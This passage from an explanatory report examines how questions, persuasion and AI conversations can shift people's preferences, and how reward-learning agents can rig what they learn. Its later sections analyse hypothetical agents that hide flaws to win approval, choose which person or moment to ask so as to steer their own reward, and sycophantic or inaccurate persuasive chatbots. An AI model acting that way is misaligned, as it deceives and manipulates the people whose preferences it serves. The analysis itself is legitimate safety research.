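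A posted questionnaire is also a weak test of how an assistant's questions might affect people, because an assistant asks repeatedly, at the moment of choice. Other kinds of measurement can have clearer effects. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* cites evidence that people walk more when they wear a pedometer, especially if they can read the step count, and report more anxiety after filling in questionnaires about the consequences of illness.

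### Prices that people make up when asked

Most people have no exact price in mind for a box of chocolates. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) showed that an irrelevant number can easily influence the price they name. In its best-known experiment, students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would pay that much for each of several products, and then stated the most they would pay. Students whose digits were above the median named prices 57 to 107 per cent higher than the rest, depending on the product.

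A social security number contains no information about chocolates, so a change in factual beliefs is unlikely to explain the difference in prices. Whether people had started from a high number or a low one, they still offered more for a better product than for a worse one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination of arbitrary price levels and consistent relative prices "coherent arbitrariness", and argue that it can create an illusion of stable underlying preferences. An agent that checks its user's answers for consistency would therefore find no problem.

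In a later paper, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (2006), the same researchers argued that people may not even know whether they would enjoy an experience. They asked some students whether they would pay to hear a professor read poetry, and others whether they would listen if he paid them. When both groups then heard that the reading was free, about a third of the first group wanted to attend, compared with fewer than one in ten of the second. Here the question may have given the students some information about the reading, because people seldom pay others to attend something pleasant.

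Researchers disagree about how well these results hold up. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the procedure in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* and found very weak effects with ordinary goods and none with lotteries. Maniadis also co-wrote another failed replication, but Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argued in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, on the blog Data Colada, that its data were entirely consistent with the original. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) pooled 53 studies in *Anchoring in Economics* and describe strong early results followed by weaker and less consistent ones. A designer should probably expect the first number a person sees to have some influence, but much less than the 2003 figures suggest.

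### Choosing as a cause of liking

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm tested whether choosing between two options changes how much people like them. Women rated household goods such as a toaster, chose one of two to keep, and rated them again. Ratings rose for the chosen item and fell for the rejected one. Brehm attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having given up something attractive, which people reduce by deciding that they never liked it much.

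Keith Chen and Jane Risen objected in 2010 that this design would produce the same result even if nobody's preferences had changed. Suppose a woman rates two hotels at 6, but each rating is off by a point, so her real liking for each hotel is equally likely to be 5 or 7. She then picks the hotel she really likes better. A quarter of the time her real liking is 7 for both, a quarter of the time it is 5 for both, and otherwise it is 7 for one and 5 for the other. Her real liking therefore averages 6.5 for the hotel she picks and 5.5 for the other. If she rates them again with fresh errors, she will on average rate the hotel she picked one point higher.

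The choice revealed a difference that the first ratings had not captured. Brehm's comparison group received an item as a gift, but this does not solve the problem, because a gift reveals nothing about what the person likes. Chen and Risen also had some participants rate everything twice before choosing, and a gap still appeared between the two ratings. An agent that looks for preference shifts by comparing ratings from before and after a choice would find them in people whose preferences never changed.

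Later experiments dealt with the objection either by subtracting the gap found in people who choose last from the gap found in people who choose between ratings, or by removing all information from the choice. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) told people that the names of two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to read, and asked them to pick one. The flashes were meaningless symbols, so the picks could not reflect any liking. People still rated the destination higher once they believed they had chosen it, but not when a computer had chosen it for them. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 studies with designs that rule out the artefact and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

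That is good evidence that choosing affects later ratings. It is weaker evidence that choosing changes what people want, since a person may rate her choice highly to seem consistent. It still suggests that asking "this one or that one?" is a poor way to measure a preference between nearly equal options without changing it, because both the Chen and Risen artefact and the real effect are largest for such options. Many learning systems tend to ask about these close pairs because the answers are hardest to predict.

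### Defending a choice one did not make

People can also adopt a preference because somebody tells them it is theirs. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On some trials they secretly swapped in the rejected face, using a conjuring trick. People noticed the switch in at most 26 per cent of these trials. In the rest, they defended a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers call this choice blindness.

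In a 2014 follow-up, the team asked people to choose between the same faces again. After an unnoticed switch, people were more likely to pick the face they had first rejected. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) gave participants false feedback on their answers to political questions, and found that people's attitudes moved towards the false answers and were still there a week later.

Politeness explains a second choice less easily than it explains an invented reason. But the person also has a false belief about what she chose the first time. Telling her about the trick and asking again would show how much of the change depends on that belief. If she goes back to her original choice, her preference was probably intact.

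Many assistants summarise what they have learned and ask the user to confirm it. Choice blindness makes this check less reliable than it seems. If the travel assistant misreads a "cheap" answer and writes "You prefer fast trips, is that right?", the woman may agree, give a reason, and start choosing fast trips. The misreading would then look like a correct inference in the assistant's records, because she confirmed it and her later choices matched it.

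### Interfaces that change the answers on purpose

When people do not answer as the human model assumes, designers usually try to improve the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead try to bring people's answers closer to what the model assumes, without changing what people want.

Their participants judge short drives by a delivery van on a grid. The van loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The van may collect more coins in one drive but make better progress towards the destination in another. Most RLHF systems assume that people prefer the drive with the higher partial return, the number of points so far. Another assumption is that people compare regret, which is how far the driving falls short of the best possible. For example, a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, although buying it was a bad decision.

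The researchers first taught everyone the scoring, so the true reward was known. They then tried to move answers towards one rule or the other by showing the relevant score beside each drive, training people to use the rule, or rewording the question. The table shows the share of answers that agreed with the target rule.

| Intervention | Target rule | Ordinary interface | With the intervention |
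|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying the score | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

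About 40 people took part in each version of the display experiment, but only nine or ten in each version of the others. Replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards partial return. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" made no significant difference, perhaps because most people already judged that way. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question written to encourage a third rule moved answers significantly towards regret instead, which suggests that designers can also change answers by accident.

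The learner usually inferred a better reward function from the adjusted answers. Training people to use partial return was an exception. Their answers fitted the model much better, but the learned reward led to comparatively poor driving, which the researchers attribute to the general difficulty of recovering a reward from partial returns. A closer fit between answers and model therefore does not guarantee that the agent has correctly inferred what the person wants.

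The design of this study almost guarantees that changing people's answers is distinct from changing what they want, because the researchers assigned the reward and tested whether people had understood it. They considered whether training had merely taught people the scoring better, but then the trained group's answers should have fitted both rules best, and they did not. A survey also gives some support. On a seven-point scale of agreement with the rule they had learned, people trained in regret averaged 6.3 and people trained in partial return only 4.2. The second group was applying a rule it only half accepted, which counts as a changed report under the definitions in the first table.

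Outside the laboratory, people act on their own preferences, not on an assigned reward. Someone who spends weeks judging an assistant's replies by their immediate outcomes may come to care more about immediate outcomes. The experiments did not test for this, but they could have done so by letting trained participants choose freely in matters of their own some weeks later. Until someone runs such a test, we can only assume that an interface changes how people express their own preferences without changing the preferences themselves.

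### A person who is still finding out what she likes

A person's choices sometimes change because she learns about herself. The coffee and tea drinker in Hadfield-Menell's thesis changes her choices as she tries each drink, although how much she enjoys each one stays the same. In the terms of the first table, she has changed a mistaken belief about her own taste.

An agent can handle this case with a fixed θ, provided that it models her as a learner. A fixed θ doesn't work for a person who forms a preference in answering, because there is no earlier preference for the agent or the person to discover. The two cases can look identical for a while, but they differ in whether the starting point matters in the end. If two groups of people begin with different drinks and both try each drink often enough, learners with the same taste end up choosing the same drink, whichever they had first, while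 people whose first choice created the preference keep choosing the drink they started with. This test fails if people never try the alternative, since a learner who liked her first coffee may go on ordering coffee for years.

Ariely and colleagues report that the arbitrariness in their experiments did not decrease with experience of the product, which counts against learning as an explanation there. The difference matters greatly for an assistant, because sampling both options helps a person who is still learning her preference but may only give a person whose preference began with the question more occasions to repeat it.

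### Two orders of the same questions

MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes a model in which preferences are malleable until a person makes a first decision, which then "imprints" them. Suppose this is true of the woman planning her journey, who has never thought about what an hour is worth to her. The assistant can ask about the same trade-off by offering her time ("Would you pay £60 to arrive five hours earlier?") or by offering her money ("Would you travel five hours longer to save £60?").

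In this example, her first answer follows the emphasis of the first question with probability 0.8. She then repeats that answer with probability 0.88, whatever the wording, which makes her as consistent as anybody else. The likeliest result is three "fast" answers if the assistant opens with time, and three "cheap" ones if it asks the same questions but opens with money. An assistant that assumes her preference is fixed multiplies the odds that she prefers speed by 7.4 after each "fast" answer and divides them by 7.4 after each "cheap" one, so the opening question can make it almost certain of either goal.

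The last three columns of the table are for an assistant that also considers a third possibility, that she had no preference before it asked. It starts by giving each possibility a probability of one third.

| Opening question and answers | Fixed-preference assistant: wants speed | Wants speed | Wants to save | Had no preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time first, three "fast" | 0.998 | 0.52 | 0.001 | 0.48 |
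| Money first, three "cheap" | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Money first, three "fast" | 0.998 | 0.81 | 0.002 | 0.18 |

Asking more questions of the same kind does not help the second assistant decide whether she had a preference all along, because she would now answer the same way whether the preference was old or new. Checking the first assistant's predictions would not expose its mistake either, because it correctly predicts that she will repeat her answer 88 per cent of the time.

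The 0.8 figure is invented, and the failed replications suggest a real opening question would have less influence. Suppose it moved the share of such people who start with "fast" only from 45 to 55 per cent. The order would then matter for far fewer of them, but the fixed-preference assistant would be just as certain about every one, including those who had no preference until it asked.

Only her first answer gives evidence about whether she had a preference. If the assistant asks about money first and she says "fast", that answer is 4.4 times as likely if she had a settled preference for speed as if she had none. If it asks about time first, the same answer is only 1.1 times as likely. An assistant that suspects she wants speed should therefore start with the question about money, which favours the cheap trip.

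## How far can conversation with an AI system shift what people want?

A ten- or fifteen-minute text conversation with an AI system can change a person's opinion on a political issue or persuade them to give money away, but there is much less evidence that it changes what people want. Most experiments measure a belief about the facts, an attitude (such as how far someone agrees with a policy), or a single act right after the conversation. A goal-inference agent has to learn a more lasting preference that guides later choices. If the travel assistant talks the woman into booking the fast train, that alone doesn't show her preference has shifted. She would also have to care more about time than before and choose accordingly on other trips.

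### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with debating champions, professional canvassers and ordinary people. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. AI persuaders raised agreement by about 13 points relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

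| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| People chosen at random | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. They chose the proposals themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many then returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect was only 1.0 point higher after the coaching, a difference that could have been chance.

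The fourth experiment measured how much people gave to charity. Participants talked either to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The donations were real but small, since nobody could give more than £1.

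### What remains months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. About two-thirds of those in the attitude experiments rated the same proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The donors received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversations, and neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

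Most of the change in attitudes was therefore temporary. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and two measurements cannot show whether the effect faded within days or over several months. The small change that remained is hard to explain as politeness towards the experimenters, since people are unlikely to keep that up for most of a year.

Changes in factual belief have also lasted beyond the conversation. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that dialogues with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction persisted at a two-month follow-up. But people may stop believing in a conspiracy without changing what they want.

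*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) bases its claim on a much smaller experiment. In it, 53 people rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then argued for a more lenient view of acts they had rated above 5 on a nine-point scale, and a stricter view of acts they had rated below 5. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later, though only 26 people had complete data for this part. Ratings of acts that people discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed.

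As in Brehm's experiment, errors in the first ratings could account for some of the change. Very high or low ratings tend to be followed by more moderate ones, and the chatbot was pushing in that direction too. The neutral condition mixed high and low ratings, so these movements could cancel out there. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. But they asked about the same acts each time, and a change in moral values should also show up in judgements of acts that the chatbot never discussed. The effect on how severely people wanted to punish the offender was also inconsistent.

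### Acting on a preference one already had

An AI system may persuade a person to act without changing her mind. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, by entering a name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a neutral chat, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. In the second study, support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations.

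The conversation changed attitudes mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while most signatures came from people who already did. So the conversation probably led many signers to act on a preference they already had. An agent that took their signatures as evidence of a new preference would identify the preference correctly but be wrong about when it began.

The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between attitude change and signatures was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first study and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second, and neither was distinguishable from zero. A real relationship would have been hard to detect, because there were so few conditions and every strategy in the second study raised signatures by a similar amount, between 16 and 24 points. Still, the result is a good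 reason not to predict behavior from studies that only measured stated attitudes.

Shopping is closer to the travel assistant's job. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro randomly designated one product in five as sponsored. When a chat assistant tried to persuade participants, 61.2 per cent chose a sponsored product, compared with 22.4 per cent when the products appeared in a search. Labelling the sponsored products and warning people beforehand only reduced the figure to 55.5 per cent. Because sponsorship was assigned at random, the difference cannot reflect what the shoppers wanted when they arrived. It could reflect what the assistant led them to believe about the products, and one purchase does not show what they would buy next time.

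### Why these conversations persuade

The best-supported explanation for changes in attitude is the amount of information the AI supplies. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27 per cent. These methods worked by getting the models to use more information, but also made the models' claims less accurate.

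In the comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues made one AI match the debaters by sending messages of about 55 words after a delay of about a minute and a half. Its usual messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. The limits cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and the AI was then no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across all the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

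The limits changed length, speed and content together, so they do not isolate the effect of the claims. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of dialogues about conspiracy theories, separates some of these factors. Halving the length of the AI's replies did not weaken its effect, nor did replacing the dialogue with a single message tailored to the person. Only telling the AI to persuade without facts and evidence weakened it substantially. So a persuader seems to need relevant evidence but may not need a long exchange to present it.

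This evidence suggests that much of the change in attitudes comes from new beliefs about the facts. A person who hears a dozen claims about what a policy would do may come to support it for reasons she already held. This explanation fits actions less well. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that supplying facts about the issue changed attitudes most but raised signatures least, by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the AI combine all the strategies, including emotional appeals and concrete plans for acting, raised signatures most, by 23.7 points.

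Tailoring a chatbot to each person has had less effect than many people feared. Hackenburg and colleagues found that it mattered less for political persuasion than training and prompting did. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version had no information about them, another could draw on their earlier conversations, and a third had a profile based on a long survey. People felt no closer to the personalised versions and accepted no more of their impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. After the first session, they were less willing to take the personalised chatbots' advice.

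Some evidence points the other way. Akbulut and colleagues cite Matz and colleagues (2024), who found that messages ChatGPT matched to people's personalities influenced them more than generic ones, including in how much they would pay or donate. These experiments also tested tailoring to personal profiles, but an assistant can tailor its advice more simply by answering the objection a person has just raised.

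### Writing assistants that lean one way

An AI system can influence people without debating them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one answer. Its suggestions changed the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a follow-up survey. The survey measured attitudes to only one subject, straight after the writing.

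A later study, *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026), helps to explain how this happens, using interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 sessions of writing with AI. Reading and judging the suggestions became a central part of the work and displaced some of the writers' own thinking. The writers did not notice the influence, and felt in full control because they could edit the text.

An agent that learns about a person from her writing could also be misled if she writes with AI. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, showed readers political paragraphs that people had written with and without AI. The writers seemed more opinionated to readers when they had used AI. The writers objected to many such distortions, yet still preferred the AI-assisted text when they knew about them. An agent reading that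 text could infer a stronger preference than the writer has, even if the AI had not changed her mind.

### Advisers with no side to argue

Most assistants have no instructions to persuade users, so experiments with neutral advisers may be a better guide to everyday use. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, gave 200 US adults three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where one's partner does not want to live. For the second dilemma, three-quarters talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything. The rest read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. After advising on each dilemma, everyone completed a values questionnaire.

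Compared with people who had read the list, people who had talked to a chatbot shifted towards personal values, such as achievement, and away from social ones, such as caring for others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. All three comparisons used the same 50 readers, so they are not independent. By the next dilemma, in the same half-hour session, the difference had almost disappeared.

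This is one of the few experiments to measure something as general as a preference, and it found only a temporary change in emphasis. More deliberate methods can have longer-lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise designed to change people's values, and researchers could still detect its effects four weeks later. A short intervention can change values, but ten minutes with a neutral chatbot does not seem to be enough for a lasting change.

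Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found no detectable effect on a choice with more money at stake. Participants talked to a chatbot, another participant or nobody, then decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity.

| Adviser | Average donation |
|---|---|
| AI chatbot | £25.80 |
| Another person | £28.30 |
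| Nobody | £30.40 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, although the data are also compatible with the chatbot reducing donations by up to £10. People rated the chatbot as far more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers. Ratings of how persuasive an AI seems are therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people do.

The chatbot may have had little effect because it adapted to the people it was advising. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity every time. But in conversation it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It also endorsed people's plans in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. Such flattery would tend to leave a preference unchanged, or perhaps make the person more confident in it.

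Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI system's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. According to the study's title, following the advice did not improve their well-being. Following advice also doesn't necessarily mean that a person's goals have changed, since someone who already wants to sleep better may simply try the method the assistant recommends.

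### Whom people turn to next

The clearest change in something like a preference is in whether people would choose to talk to an AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or with a stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute conversation. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. The effect appeared whichever partner people had originally wanted.

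The same paper reports a trial with OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned them different topics. Before and after the trial, the researchers asked participants whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal matters and whether they would choose to talk to a human, and participants could say yes to both.

| Daily conversations | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
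|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Non-personal topics | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

This is stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison because the group with non-personal topics also used ChatGPT every day. But the answers are still statements about the future. The researchers did not observe whom people later confided in, or ask them again after the daily conversations had stopped.

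A change of belief could also explain much of the result. In the five-minute experiments, people rated the AI after talking to it as more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected. They may have wanted a sympathetic listener all along and learned that the AI could be one.

Flattery may matter more in shifting what people want than in persuasion. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five studies with 3,075 participants, including one study that lasted three weeks. By the end of it, people using a sycophantic AI, which readily affirms what users think, were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their social lives. When offered a choice of AI styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made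 them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

Repeated contact had small effects in the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues. With each session, people felt a little closer to the chatbot (by 0.19 standard deviations) and became slightly more willing to take its advice (by 0.08), whether or not it was personalised. After five days, two of the three groups were less comfortable asking other people for advice; the exception was the group whose chatbot used the survey profile. Every group talked to a chatbot, so these changes may have come partly or wholly from answering the same questions every day.

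### A paid session and months with one assistant

Some features of these experiments probably exaggerate an assistant's influence. Researchers pay participants to stay in the conversation and read long replies, while someone at home can close the chat. The political studies also gave the AI one position to argue and measured the result immediately, whereas people outside a study hear from friends, newspapers and rival advisers before they next have to choose.

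Other features could hide an effect. A travel assistant may advise the same woman dozens of times, on decisions that matter to her, and remember what worked. Repeated nudges might add up, or a second nudge might have no effect because she has already heard the argument. Hackenburg and colleagues leave this question open. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of persuasive conversations that the same people held with AI in four weekly sessions. Researchers can use it to study repeated contact, but four weeks is short compared with how long people use an assistant.

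These experiments provide only limited evidence about the preferences that guide later choices. A single conversation can shift what a person says or does that day, and a month of personal conversations can change whom she says she would confide in. But no experiment followed people's choices across new situations for months while holding the relevant facts constant, so these experiments cannot rule out a slow change in what people want.

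Timing matters for an agent that learns from people's answers. If the travel assistant explains the advantages of the fast train and then asks the woman about her priorities, her answer will reflect any temporary effect of the advice before that effect has faded. In the political experiments, the effect was nearly seven times as large straight after the conversation as it was months later.

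## When does an agent gain by steering the preferences it learns?

An agent gains by steering what it learns about a person's preferences when some preferences are easier to satisfy than others and its actions affect which one it ends up serving. It can change what the person wants, or change only the evidence it gets about what she wants, for example by asking her at a moment when it can predict her answer.

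### Approval from a person who cannot see the flaws

The early critics of CIRL who described the circular preferences and the unsolved puzzle also described a third case, in which an agent builds houses for a person who either approves each finished house or has it torn down. If the agent builds openly, any flaws are visible, and 80 per cent of its houses have none. It can also build in a way that hides every flaw, but it doesn't know whether the person minds being deceived.

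| Outcome | Value if she hates deception | Value if she likes deception |
|---|---|---|
| She approves an openly built house | 10 | 10 |
| She rejects a house of either kind | 0 | 0 |
| She approves a house built to hide flaws | −100 | 11 |

The agent assumes that the player is optimal, so she would know how it had built the house and would reject a deceptive one if she hated deception. It therefore expects nothing worse than a rejected house. The critics do not specify the starting odds that she hates deception. If those odds are even, a deceptive house is worth 5.5 on average and an open one 8, because she rejects one open house in five. But her reaction to a deceptive house would also show the agent whether she hates deception, and if she approved it, every later house would be worth 11 instead of 8. By its own calculation, an agent that expects to build at least three houses therefore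 does best to start with a deceptive one.

The actual person cannot see the flaws, so she approves the house. The agent concludes that she likes deception and keeps hiding flaws. If she hates deception, each house is worth −100 to her.

This agent misjudges what the person can see, but it doesn't try to bias its own conclusion. Suppose it could predict her approval but still interpreted it as the approval of someone who knew about the flaws. It would then expect 11 from the first house, and would hide flaws even if it were building only one.

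An agent cannot expect to steer its conclusions by choosing its questions if it predicts a person's answers with the same model it uses to interpret them. Some answers would raise the probability it gives a goal and others would lower it, but by Bayes' rule these changes average to zero when weighted by how likely the agent thinks each answer is. If the agent uses different models for prediction and interpretation, the changes need not average to zero. It can then look for questions whose answers it can predict but will still treat as evidence.

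### A child who chooses which parent to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that act on a reward function while still learning it. In their main example, a child who can't decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Success is easier in banking, so the child gets a reward of 10 after learning to want banking and 1 after learning to want medicine.

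They call a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of actions changes the reward function it can expect to learn. In an unriggable process, that expectation is the same whatever the agent does. A process is uninfluenceable if the conclusion depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but cannot control. In symbols, a process is uninfluenceable if there is a fixed rule P(R | μ) such that

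P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here R is a reward function, h is the full record of the agent's actions and observations, and μ describes how the environment would respond to any action. In the example, μ is what each parent would say to the child. A child who believes whichever parent answers falls into different categories depending on its prior over μ.

| What the child believes about the parents | Chance of learning "banker" from the mother | Chance of learning "banker" from the father | Type of process |
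|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the child learns an answer that was already settled, whichever parent it asks. If the child knows that they disagree, it can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask, and it learns nothing from the answer.

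In the middle case, suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain that banking is the right career without knowing what the father would have said. For the process to be uninfluenceable, banking would therefore have to be right even when the parents disagree. But asking the father would make the child equally certain of medicine, so medicine would also have to be right when they disagree. No fixed rule can satisfy both requirements, so the conclusion depends partly on which parent the child asks.

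Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Future evidence may change the agent's beliefs about μ, but its expected future belief equals its current belief, whatever it plans to do. Since the rule P(R | μ) is fixed, the expected reward function is also the same for every plan.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has a matching uninfluenceable one that leads to the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore to the same best behaviour. For parents who answer independently, one such matching process uses implausible rules for what the child should want. If the parents would disagree, the correct reward function is half the banker's reward plus half the doctor's. If both would say "banker", it is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's. After a single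 answer of "banker", these two cases average out to exactly the banker's reward.

So an unriggable process can still leave room for manipulation. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. The chance that the reward is for a white win is still one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains from the swap, because it's much easier to lose a chess game on purpose than to win one.

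### Accepting a certain loss

Rigging can lead an agent to do something that is worse under every goal it might have. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because it would get 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 point after asking the father. But if the goal were fixed in advance, as either banker or doctor, the child would score 1 point more by asking the father.

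Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss of this kind. They also prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy accept one. A relabelling keeps the learning rules but changes the reward function attached to each conclusion. A riggable process may therefore cause no certain loss with its current reward functions, but it would with some others.

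The researchers then trained agents by trial and error on a four-by-three grid. A pile of money lies one step north of the start, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope lies one step south, worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Each turn subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. An agent that has asked nobody treats the two careers as equally likely.

They compared this ordinary agent with a "counterfactual" agent, which treats the career the mother would name as the right one, whether or not it asks her. They also used her answer to determine the true scores.

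| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its score by its own count | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
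| The same as each other, either equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent knows what the mother will say, but only an answer it has received can change its reward function, so it walks to her to ask and then back, which takes five turns instead of one. In the second row, it knows that either parent would send it to the stethoscope. By not asking, it keeps its reward function half "banker", so the money still counts for 5. In the third row, it saves two turns by asking the father, who is nearer, and scores badly whenever the mother disagrees with him.

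That third result depends on the choice of standard. If the father's answer had been the right one, asking him would not have been a mistake. The pointless question and the refusal to ask, however, are faults in the learning process itself. If a consistent Bayesian agent were sure what both parents would say, it would already have drawn its conclusion. A system that learns only from recorded ratings can have the same fault as the ordinary agent, because predicting a rating does not change what it has learned.

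### Choosing when to ask

Armstrong and colleagues' example of choosing which parent to ask also applies to attention, which they do not discuss. If a person answers differently when rested than when distracted, an agent can influence the answer by choosing when to ask.

Suppose the travel assistant considers the woman equally likely to want speed or to want to save money. It can always get a seat on the fast train, but a cheap seat only 60 per cent of the time. A booking that suits her scores 1, and anything else scores 0. The assistant lists the fast ticket first and has learned that she taps the first ticket whenever she is on the phone. But it still interprets every tap with the Boltzmann formula, which assumes that she is paying attention and picks the ticket that suits her with probability 0.88.

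| When the assistant asks | Probability of "speed" it expects to reach | Value it expects | Real value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| When she is free | 0.50 on average | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| During a call | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

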